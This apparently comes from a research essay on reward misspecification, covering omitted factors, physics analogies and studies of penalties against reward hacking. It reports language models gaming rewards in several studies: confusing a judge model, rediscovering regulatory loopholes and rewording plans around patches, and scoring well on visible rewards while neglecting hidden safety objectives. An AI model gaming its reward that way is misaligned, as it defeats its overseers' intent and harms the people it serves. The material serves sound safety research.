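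Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI learned its reward from their sessions, it might be rewarded for each short success, and it would lose that reward once the patient was cured. It could then earn the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises indefinitely. The company could correct this when it noticed, but the AI might settle on another intermediate step that also needed correcting.

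## Can an idealised objective predict which omitted factors matter?

The theorems about competing attributes explain why omissions do harm, but they assume a full list of what people care about. A designer who had that list could write it into the objective. Before training, the designer usually has only the idealised objective and a rough sense of what it leaves out. If the designer could tell from that objective which omissions were dangerous, they could correct for them in advance. Simple models in physics sometimes do indicate which omitted factors matter.

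### The gas law and its corrections

The ideal gas law relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n, with a constant R:

pV = nRT

The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, and each one shows where a correction belongs. If molecules take up room, they have less than V to move in. If they attract one another, they push less on the walls, and the pressure is lower than the law predicts. Johannes van der Waals put both corrections into his doctoral thesis of 1873:

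(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here b is the volume that one mole of molecules takes up, and a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another. According to *Mathematical Analysis of the van der Waals Equation* (2022), the new equation also predicts the transition between gas and liquid.

The ideal law shows where a and b go, but not how large they are. Chemists get those numbers by measuring each gas. With standard values, one mole at 300 kelvin gives these pressures:

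| Gas and container | Ideal law | Van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | −0.4% |
| Carbon dioxide, 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | −10% |
| Helium, 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 25.5 bar | +2% |

The two corrections change the pressure in opposite directions. Under these conditions, attraction has the larger effect in carbon dioxide and molecular volume does in helium. Someone who knew only the ideal law and its assumptions could put both corrections in the right place in the equation and still not know whether the real pressure was higher or lower than the law predicts.

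In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called simplifications of this sort Galilean idealisations. Scientists deliberately leave something out to make a problem manageable, then improve the model by gradually adding it back. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) retells his example of Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr used Newtonian mechanics for the electron, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Sommerfeld later added relativity, which refined the energy levels and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. At speeds far below that of light, Sommerfeld's version gives the same results as Bohr's.

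*Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes McMullin's condition that the technique works only if the original model idealises the real structure of the object. Gas molecules do move around in a container, so there is a real volume to correct. Adding detail could not have fixed the mechanical models physicists once built of a light-carrying ether, because there was no ether.

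### Learning from a false model's errors

Scientists can also use a simple model to find and measure a factor that its assumptions don't point to. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, takes an example from genetics. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and genes that lie far apart get separated more often than close neighbours. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane derived a formula for how often this happens:

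R = ½(1 − e^(−2D))

R is the share of eggs or sperm with a new combination of two genes, and D is the distance between the genes, where 0.01 is one map unit. A second exchange between the same two genes reverses the first, so R falls further below D as D grows. The formula assumes that one exchange does not change the chance of another nearby.

Wimsatt's *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* compares the formula with Muller's fruit fly data. Haldane's curve falls noticeably below the straight line R = D at about 5 map units, but Muller's data stayed close to the line until about 23. Second exchanges were therefore rarer than the formula assumed. Sturtevant had already suggested in 1913 that one exchange prevents others nearby, an effect that geneticists call interference. The formula has no term for interference, but Wimsatt uses its error to estimate how far interference reaches. Subtracting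 5 from 23.4 gives about 18 or 19 map units.

This works only when people can trace a model's errors to a particular part of it. Wimsatt adds that a good fit doesn't prove that the missing factors are unimportant. A model without natural selection may match the pattern of extinctions even though selection caused many of the individual ones. He also describes a common bias among scientists repairing models, who tend to add detail about the parts of a system when the fault lies in how the model treats the system's surroundings. The language models that revise rewards similarly tend to retune existing terms when the reward may need a new one.

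### Does a reward function state its assumptions?

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, use Boumans's distinction between three ways a model can leave out a factor. Modellers may assume that the factor is absent, that it is too small to matter, or that it stays constant. People who write rewards make the same assumptions. Alice's reward omits lava because she expects none. A delivery robot's reward omits the dust the robot raises because there is so little of it. A taxi's reward omits passenger survival because passengers have always survived.

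Each assumption suggests a different check. Alice could look for lava before using the robot somewhere new, the robot's owner could measure the dust, and the taxi company could watch for situations in which survival is no longer certain. But the reward function doesn't record any of these assumptions. It gives lava, dust and survival a weight of zero, the same weight it gives the number of leaves on a tree outside, which nobody cares about. Inverse reward design recovers a little of the missing information by considering which environment the designer had in mind, but only the designer could supply the rest, and even the designer may not know it.

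Measurements can also contradict a physical model's predictions. If the ideal gas law predicts 24.9 bar and the gauge reads 22.4, something is missing from the law. But a robot that takes the vase route receives the score that its reward function assigns to that route, so measuring the reward can't reveal an error. The discrepancy appears only when a person judges the run, and that judgement contains information that the stated objective lacks. Reward repair therefore closely resembles Wimsatt's method, with human comparisons in place of the fruit flies.

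Even in science, adding back what a model left out is seldom enough to correct it. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that the missing factors may be too numerous to specify, and may depend on one another, so that adding one changes the rest of the model. The room with the vase has the same difficulty on a small scale, because the vase penalty was sufficient until a penalty for soiling the rug was added.

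Some scientists idealise without intending to restore what they leave out. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories. Knuuttila and Morgan explain that one of these kinds, minimalist idealisation, keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon because further detail wouldn't explain it any better. A minimal model of a pendulum, for example, can leave out the colour of the weight because colour doesn't affect the swing. To defend an idealised objective on the same grounds, the designer of a reward needs a comparable reason to think that an omission doesn't affect the outcome.

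Knuuttila and Morgan also report that the philosophers Elgin and Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would hardly change the prediction. For objectives, the corresponding question is how much true value a system loses by ignoring an omitted factor. When the factor has a small weight, calculus gives an approximate answer.

### The cost of ignoring a small term

Let P be the stated objective and suppose the true objective is

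U = P + eQ

where Q is the omitted factor and e is a small weight. The system chooses the settings that make P as high as possible. Assume that these settings lie inside the permitted range and not at its edge. The slope of P there is zero in every direction, like the ground at the top of a hill.

How far the system should have moved from this peak depends on two things. The gradient ∇Q gives the slope of Q at the peak. The Hessian H, a table of the second derivatives of P, describes how sharply P curves downwards around it. If the system moves a small distance d in some direction, the true objective changes by about

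e∇Q·d + ½d·Hd

The first part is the gain from the omitted factor. The second part is negative, and is what the stated objective loses. The move with the best total is

d = e(−H)⁻¹∇Q

Putting this back into the previous expression gives the true value that the system loses by staying at the peak of P:

loss ≈ ½e² ∇Q·(−H)⁻¹∇Q

The loss from omitting a term is proportional to the square of its weight e, so a term with a tenth of the weight causes only a hundredth of the loss. The loss also depends on the inverse of P's curvature, so it is largest in directions where P is nearly flat. In those directions, the system could have done much better on Q while giving up very little of P.

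As an illustration, suppose a robot is driving down a corridor. Let x be the difference between its speed and the speed that the stated objective favours, and let y be its distance to the right of the centre line. The stated objective is

P = −2x² − 0.05y²

People would also slightly prefer the robot to go faster and keep further to the right, so Q = x + y and e = 0.1. The second derivatives of P are −4 for x and −0.1 for y. Changing their signs and inverting them gives 0.25 and 10, and both slopes of Q are 1, so

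loss = ½ × 0.01 × (0.25 + 10) ≈ 0.051

Speed accounts for 0.00125 of this loss and position for 0.05, which is 40 times as much. The best policy would raise the speed by only 0.025 but move the robot a full unit to the right. A designer who knew only P and had time for one question about people's preferences could therefore have worked out that they should ask about position.

### Where the calculation fails

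That advice assumed that people care about x and y equally. If a unit of speed mattered seven times as much to them as a unit of position, speed would account for more of the loss, because 7² × 0.25 = 12.25, which exceeds 10. The stated objective determines the curvature but not the slopes of Q, which depend on the people whose preferences the designer left out.

The calculation also breaks down as P gets flatter. In the table, the coefficient of y² in P shrinks while everything else stays the same.

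| Coefficient of y² | Loss from ignoring y | Best position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 unit to the right |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 units to the right |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 100 units to the right |
| 0 | No finite answer | No finite answer |

A robot that should move 100 units to the right will hit a wall first. The formula holds only for small moves, and by the third row the moves are no longer small. In the last row the calculation divides by zero. If the corridor extends 2 units on each side of the centre line, the best position is against the right-hand wall. The robot loses 0.2 if it stays in the middle and 0.4 if it drifts to the left-hand wall. These losses depend on the width of the corridor and on people's preferences, neither of which is in P.

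This last row includes every variable that the stated objective never mentions, unless the variable affects something the objective does mention. The robot's reward also doesn't change with the colour of the walls, the smell of the room or the position of a photograph on a shelf. The formula would rank all of these as the most dangerous omissions, so it is least useful for the factors that designers forget.

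A small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect either. Bakshi's handout describes a falling body, an example from the philosopher John Norton, with g for gravity and a small coefficient of friction µ:

v = (g/µ)(1 − e^(−µt)) ≈ gt − ½gµt²

Without friction, a falling body's speed after t seconds would be gt. If g is 9.8 metres per second squared and µ is 0.01 per second, leaving out friction causes an error of only 0.5% after one second. After 300 seconds, the frictionless formula gives 2,940 metres per second, while the true speed is 931. Subtracting ½gµt², the first correction for friction, gives −1,470, which would mean the body was moving upwards. The correction improves the estimate near the start of the fall but makes it worse by the end. A corrective term fitted to small departures from a stated objective could fail in the same way once the departures become large.

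*Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (2022) argues that idealised models can explain things even when their idealisations are neither Galilean nor harmless. That may be true of explanation, but designers need more from an objective because a system will act on it. A model that explains a pendulum's swing does no damage by omitting a person in its path, but a system acting on an objective with a similar omission could hurt someone.

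### What a stated objective can show

The stated objective becomes more informative when the designer combines it with a model of the world. The designer can then hold some feature constant, find the best score that the system can still get, and see how much it would have to give up. In the room with the vase, the results are:

| What must stay undamaged or unchanged | Best stated score | Cost to the robot |
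|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The colour of the walls | 10 | 0 |
| The rug | 10 | 0 |
| The vase | 6 | 4 |
| The vase and the rug | 3 | 7 |

Nobody has to state preferences to produce this table. A cost of 4 means the robot has a reason to break the vase. A cost of zero means the robot gains nothing by changing the walls, so the objective doesn't constrain them, and they could still change by accident.

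Protecting the rug also appears to have no effect on the robot's score, because its highest-scoring route doesn't touch the rug. But protecting the vase lowers the score by 4 and protecting both lowers it by 7, so the robot gains 3 by soiling the rug once the vase is off limits. The designer therefore has to test combinations of features as well as single ones, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. The robot that asks permission before it changes things faces a similar search.

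Now suppose an empty cardboard tube stands where the vase stood, and knocking it over saves the same number of steps. The robot loses 4 by protecting the tube, just as it did by protecting the vase. The designer can learn from the stated objective which variables it leaves free and which ones the robot has a strong incentive to change, but not which of them people value. This is still useful, because the designer can ignore most of the free variables and ask people about the rest. The theorem that unnamed attributes fall to their minimum can't replace those questions, because it assumes that people value every attribute.

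The world model also has to contain the vase. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses systems that plan with an explicit world model. People often used to write the model and the goal together, so the model might include only what mattered for the goal. If a system learns its model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know what is in it, but a large learned model may also include side effects that the person never thought of. The paper gives six reasons why people leave side effects out of a goal, and a detailed world model would help with some more than others.

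| Why the goal leaves out a side effect | Would a detailed world model help? |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't realise it could happen | Yes, if the model predicts it |
| The person misunderstands a term in the model, such as how small "small" is | Only partly |
| The person doesn't know which terms the model contains | Yes, if the system lists the changes it expects |
| The model has no term for it | No |
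| The model wrongly treats it as impossible | No |
| The person expects the system to use common sense | It would reveal the effect but not whether it matters |

Klassen and colleagues use the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal refers only to the factory, but the world model records which squares have oil on them, so a planner can predict the oil trail and clean up part of it. One method minimises the number of changed facts, so it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Another keeps as many of the animals' goals achievable as possible. This identifies harm, but someone must first specify what those goals might be.

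### Factors that never vary and factors that always appear

A system could look for the missing factors in examples of good behaviour instead of asking people. Suppose it studies ten successful drives to an airport. On all ten, the passengers survived and the car emitted carbon dioxide, so the records contain the same evidence about both factors. If the system assumes that people want whatever the successes have in common, it will value emissions as well as survival, but if it ignores whatever was the same on every drive, it will ignore survival too.

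Adding bad examples only partly solves this problem. Suppose the system is also given ten drives that passengers disliked because of jerky braking. The car emitted carbon dioxide on these drives too, so emissions don't distinguish good drives from bad ones, and the system can ignore emissions. But the passengers also survived the bad drives, so the same reasoning leads the system to ignore survival. To separate the two factors, it needs an example in which someone dies. Designers can simulate or describe such a drive, but only if they think of it. They also have to mark how bad each example is, since a jerky ride is much less bad than a fatal one.

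The stated objective can help a designer notice that it leaves out the passengers' survival. The designer can use a simulator to find the fastest possible drive and compare it with recorded drives. At full speed the passengers are no longer certain to survive, but the car's colour stays the same, so the designer knows to ask about survival and not about colour. This works only if the simulator includes crashes, which one trained only on safe drives might not.

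The stated objective of minimising travel time doesn't help predict whether carbon dioxide matters. The fastest drive may well use more fuel, so emissions and the risk of death would rise together, but travel time doesn't explain why people want to prevent deaths and don't care about carbon dioxide in itself. Even the right answer about carbon dioxide is complicated, because people do care about some of its effects.

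A designer could avoid these questions by requiring every feature to stay within the range it had in the examples. That would protect the passengers even if no one mentioned them. But it would also prevent the car from driving tomorrow, because the date is a feature and no example has tomorrow's date. The designer therefore has to decide which features may change, which requires knowing what matters.

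Examples can also hide an ambiguity in the objective. Suppose that every box in training was sealed, and that the robot later carries an open box and spills its contents on the way. It is unclear whether this counts as a delivery, because the box and its contents always arrived together in training. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term model splintering for cases in which a better description of the world leaves an old concept unclear. The concept of the pressure of a gas is a mild example. The ideal gas law gives a single pressure for one mole of gas in a litre container at 300 kelvin, but the van der Waals equation gives a different pressure for each gas.

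In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places such changes on a continuum. They range from repainting a car, which obviously leaves it a car, to changes in the basic categories people use to describe the world, where the right answer may be very unclear. If a system can detect that one of its terms has split, it can stop and ask what the designer meant. In this way, an objective can help predict some of its own failures. But the warning covers only terms that the objective contains, so a broken vase wouldn't trigger it, because "20 on arrival" is as clear as before.

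### Predicting from the fully informed objective

The fully informed objective would be a much better predictor, because subtracting the stated objective from it would give every omitted factor with its correct weight. But a designer who could do this subtraction would already know the omitted factors and wouldn't need to predict them.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar ideal. On a demanding reading of McMullin, scientists may rely on a simplified model only if they can add back everything it leaves out. Luo and Chua reject this requirement because nobody has a complete description of the world. By that standard, physicists in the 1920s were not justified in using Bohr's model, since nobody knew what was inside a proton. Luo and Chua think it is enough to compare a model with a somewhat more realistic one, or with a measurement. Bohr's model could be compared with Sommerfeld's,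 which was more realistic but still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Bohr's model also gained support because its prediction of the Rydberg constant, which appears in the formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, came close to the measured value.

Designers can proceed in the same piecemeal way, without finding out what someone would want after unlimited reflection. They can show the owner a simulation of the vase route, mention that the vase is a copy, and ask again. The owner is now better informed, so the difference between the two answers indicates which facts mattered. Knuuttila and Morgan's account of modelling supports this approach. Scientists mostly don't start from the whole world and remove things from it, so they have no list of removals to reverse. Similarly, designers don't write a reward by deleting terms from a complete statement of human values.

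Repeated reflection, unlike repeated measurement of the Rydberg constant, may not converge on one answer, which weakens the comparison with physics. A person's conclusion can depend on which explanation they hear first. It may also be unclear which parts of their present judgement are mistakes. For instance, people usually blame someone less for letting a vase fall than for knocking it over. A fully informed designer might regard this as a bias to correct or as a moral distinction to keep, and a system that predicts omissions from the fully informed objective would have to determine which.

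An idealised objective is much easier to obtain, because somebody has already written it down. If the world model is accurate, it also determines which variables an optimiser would tend to change. The two objectives are more useful together, because the stated one can produce a short list of likely changes and slightly better-informed people can then say which of those they would mind.

### Language models as forecasters

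Klassen and colleagues suggested that planners could use general knowledge about human preferences and social norms to fill gaps in the goals people give them. Language models now have much of this knowledge. Before training an agent, a designer could give a language model the reward function and a description of the environment and ask which side effects to expect. The model could probably tell a vase from a cardboard tube, a distinction missing from the stated objective.

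To judge such forecasts, researchers would need to measure both hit rate and precision. The hit rate is the share of harmful omissions that the model named in advance, and precision is the share of its warnings that turned out to be right. A high hit rate means little on its own, because a model can get one by listing everything in the room. If it lists 50 possible side effects and only the damage to the vase and the rug matters, its hit rate is 100% but its precision is 4%. A designer who adds a penalty for each of the 50 may end up with a robot that doesn't move.

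The evidence about foresight is indirect and mixed. Xiaomi's search, before training, for ways to cheat suggests that loopholes may be predictable, because an agent can test a suspected loophole by trying it. It can't test in the same way whether people would mind a dirty rug. Eureka's uneven rewards for pressing a button showed that a language model can write a plausible reward without foreseeing its effects in training.

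*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in existing small gridworlds, designed to test AI safety, where part of the objective is hidden. The models had no training on these tasks. Frontier models systematically earned high scores on the reward they could observe and did worse on the hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. The models were acting rather than forecasting, and a model that ignores a side effect while pursuing a score might still name it when asked. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model will apply its knowledge of human preferences unprompted.

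*SimHack* (2026) predicts, before training, when reward hacking will begin. It defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts involve hacking. The method learns how hacking develops from a small number of earlier training runs, then simulates the planned run. The researchers used these predictions to choose safer training curricula and to find the prompts that contributed most to hacking. In the training runs that followed, hacking began later and the models did better at the task without relying on it. But someone has to be able to recognise hacking in the sampled attempts to measure its onset. The method can predict when a known fault will spread, but the designer still needs another way to discover a factor that nobody has thought to check.

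## Do corrective terms hold under stronger optimisation?

Suppose the designer has set penalties of 15 for the vase and 8 for the rug, tuned on a robot whose planner found only three routes. That robot takes the clean route, which scores 3. A better planner might find a fourth route, 11 steps long, on which the robot goes behind a bookcase and knocks over a lamp. The lamp has no penalty, so this route scores 9, and the robot with the better planner takes it under the same objective.

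Some researchers test whether corrective terms hold under stronger optimisation by strengthening the optimiser while keeping the reward fixed, or by changing the correction's weight while keeping the optimiser fixed. Others accept that the reward will have gaps and add terms that limit how far a system can exploit them.

### Stronger agents on the same reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens to the true reward when agents trained on a faulty one become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mostly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more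 accurate observations.

Five of the nine rewards led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the highway example, the stated reward was average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but networks above a certain size kept the car waiting on the ramp. A designer who tested only the small networks and extended the trend would have had no warning of this change.

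In the pandemic task, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward because restrictions without a visible outbreak are unpopular, and its objective omitted this political cost.

In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who cares about the total cost of treatment, but the stated reward covered only medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits would have. The behaviour changed gradually in this case.

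Four of the nine rewards contained every term but gave one too little weight, and only one of these four did harm. The other five replaced a goal with a related measure, left something out or measured only part of the road, and four of them did harm. Nine rewards are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a weak corrective term is safer than a missing one. A weak term may still become harmful with longer training. In Riverraid, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement counted as harmless in the main comparison, but longer training on it first raised and then lowered the true reward.

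Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three main detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

These experiments changed the agent's capability and kept the reward fixed, so they are good evidence that greater capability alone can make a tolerable reward harmful. But the researchers designed the faulty rewards themselves, so the experiments don't show how often this happens to rewards that people have tried to correct.

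### Penalties at up to 20 times their original weight

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) varied the weight of the penalties. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

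A language model reads the rules and a list of points for different outcomes, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences from a fixed description of the system, and adds up the points. Training rewards plans that score well compared with others in the same batch, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, but when a plan succeeds through one, the researchers' system writes a new rule, called a patch, to close it and adds the patch to the rules. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing.

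The main measure is recall, the share of the real amendments whose loopholes the model rediscovered at any point. Training reached 61% on the real regulations, compared with 43% for the same model with fixed weights and the growing list of patches in its prompt. In the invented worlds, however, training found fewer of the loopholes (52%) than sampling many plans from the untrained model did (61%).

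In the penalty test, Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative score by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left positive scores unchanged. In a social-media system, for example, the penalty for a suspended account is normally 100 points, so at the highest setting it was 2,000. They retrained the model at each setting on all 32 real regulations. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed largely flat, and the model still rediscovered most of the loopholes at 20 times the original penalties.

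This is probably because a loophole follows the letter of the rules, so it may never trigger a penalty. Similarly, raising the vase penalty never moved the robot off the rug route. Unlike Li and Shi's theorem prover, the model also didn't give up under the heavy penalties, probably because success still earned its full reward.

Liu and colleagues then tried several general restraints on training, using three of the real systems: an insider trading rule, international tax rules and bankruptcy law.

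| Change to training | Settings | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Temperature 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Less or more randomness in the model's writing (temperature) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Five weights from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Term for the randomness (entropy) of the model's choices | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |
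| Resetting the trainable weights | Every 3 steps | 0.67 |

The best setting lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57 by narrowing the range of plans the model tried. Recall for each system moves in steps of a tenth, which suggests ten amendments per system, so the improvement is about four loopholes out of 30. Most of the other differences are one or two loopholes in either direction and could easily be noise.

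The patches were more specific corrections, because each one named a loophole the model had just used. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems, and the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. Most systems reached their highest score early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and its later plans often used an old mechanism, reworded to match the patch against it. This is close to Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. In four of the five systems, the pass rate was zero in the last round, which may mean the accumulated patches had started to block whatever the model wrote.

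Recall counts each loophole once if the model ever finds it, so the penalty test shows that heavier penalties don't stop discovery, but not how often the trained model would use a loophole or how much harm it would do. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them before training began. The researchers multiplied penalties that were already on the list, and they hadn't aimed any of these at the loopholes. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage, and caution that they tested only open-weight models and a few defences.

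### Limits on departure from a reference policy

Another kind of correction penalises the system for behaving differently from a reference policy that people already find acceptable, without naming any specific harm. *Correlated Proxies* explains why this might work. Designers usually choose a stated reward because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In everyday driving, for example, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. The correlation fails in situations that ordinary drivers hardly ever create, such as a car staying on the ramp indefinitely.

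Let r be the correlation between the stated and true rewards across the situations and actions that come up under the reference policy. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then, for any positive r,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stated gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the trained policy's share of time spent on it divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios over the trained policy's behaviour, minus 1, so it is zero if the two policies behave identically.

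With r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. Suppose the stated gain is 2 and χ² is 6.25. The formula subtracts 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 from 2 and divides by 0.8, so the true gain is at least 0.625. If the policy gets the same stated gain by moving much further from the reference, with χ² = 25, the lower limit is −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

This suggests training the system to maximise

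stated return − λ × √χ²

where the weight λ is the standard deviation of the stated reward times √(1 − r²). A stated reward that tracks the true one closely needs a smaller penalty.

The inequality holds for every policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does, however powerful the optimiser that found it. This is a stronger guarantee than learned corrections usually have. The repaired insulin reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, stopped protecting the patient when training went on too long. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive lower limit. The designer also needs to know r, which depends on the true reward, and could estimate it by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

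The usual KL penalty on language models compares the trained policy's choices of action with the reference policy's, one situation at a time. Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the trained policy always does something that the reference does 1 time in 100. The KL divergence is 4.6 and the χ² divergence is 99. If the reference does it 1 time in 10,000, the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.2, while the χ² divergence rises to 9,999.

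Comparing individual actions can also miss changes that build up. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations that the two policies reach would reveal this.

*Correlated Proxies* tested these limits on five tasks. The table shows the true reward (higher is better). The highway and insulin figures are in thousands.

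| Training | Highway | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Stated reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not run |

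For a language model that gives single replies, limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent. In every task, the χ² limit prevented the collapse caused by optimising the stated reward alone, and the policy did better than the reference policy.

The pandemic task is the one in which the stated reward omits a factor, political cost, and the limit helped least there. Training on the true reward improved on the reference policy by 9.6 points, while the χ² limit achieved about a tenth of that improvement and the best variant about a fifth. In the insulin task, the χ² limit achieved more than four fifths of the corresponding improvement. A limit on departure from the reference policy can stop an omission from doing more harm, but it does not reward the system for reducing the political cost that the reference policy already had.

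The results use the weight that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't see in practice, but the χ² limit worked over a wider range of weights than the usual limit. The language-model column also needs care because its "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train on that model directly because they found that a policy could exploit it too, given enough optimisation pressure.

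### Steering away from sharp peaks

A limit on departure also restricts useful learning, since a system can't improve much without changing. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the model move as far as it likes but steer it away from places where the stated reward changes abruptly. They maximise

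J − γ × ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average stated reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak but large on the sides of a sharp one, so the penalty favours broad, gentle peaks.

The argument for this method starts with two nearly identical answers that get very different scores. If the true quality of answers changes only gradually, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A model that settles on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so it is probably relying on errors in the reward. The proof assumes continuous actions and a particular kind of random policy. Language models have neither, so the case for using the method on them rests on experiments.

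To apply the penalty, the training system computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to adjust the update. In one set-up, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the answers.

The clearest test used school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a small language model acting as a judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

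| Source of reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model learned to confuse the judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Both penalties prevented this, and the gradient penalty allowed more learning. When the reward came from a reliable rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. In a separate run without a penalty, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so it could also be used as a warning sign.

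Ackermann and colleagues found further evidence that staying close to the original isn't what protects a model. In a summarisation task, they kept a KL penalty but regularly replaced its reference model with the current one, so that the model could drift in stages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, up from 62% with a fixed reference model. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't give the same improvement. However, replacing the reference model made no real difference for the largest of the newer models in that test.

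The method can fail because a wrong answer can also lie at a flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then cause reward hacking, and that a small gradient could be mistaken for a sign that the answer is right. They didn't observe this in their experiments. An omitted factor might well create the problem, because changing it doesn't change the value of the stated objective.

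### A limit on distance gives no direction

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask what penalties of these kinds can guarantee. They study training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack.

Take a KL penalty with weight β, and let K be the model's divergence from the reference. If training starts at the reference and the checker already accepts a share p₀ of the answers, then under exact gradient ascent

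K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

The trained model's hack rate can differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2). Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers at the start and β is 20. Then K is at most 0.02, and the hack rate can change by at most 0.1. If 10% of the reference's answers are hacks, the trained model's hack rate will be between 0% and 20%. With β = 0.1, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't exclude any hack rate.

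A strong enough penalty limits how much the model changes, but the hack rate may still double or fall to zero within that limit. Moya and colleagues also show that a related penalty can increase errors. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, only one of which is right. The reference model gives the right one half the time, and the current model gives it 80% of the time. A term that restores the reference model's balance between the two answers pulls the current model's accuracy back towards 50%.

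The general argument compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, one group of accepted answers is right and another is wrong (the hacks), and in the second, the groups are swapped. The checker accepts the same answers in both worlds, so the training record is identical, and any penalty based on that record makes the same adjustment. An adjustment that reduces hacks in one world therefore reduces right answers in the other, so no such penalty can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers in both worlds.

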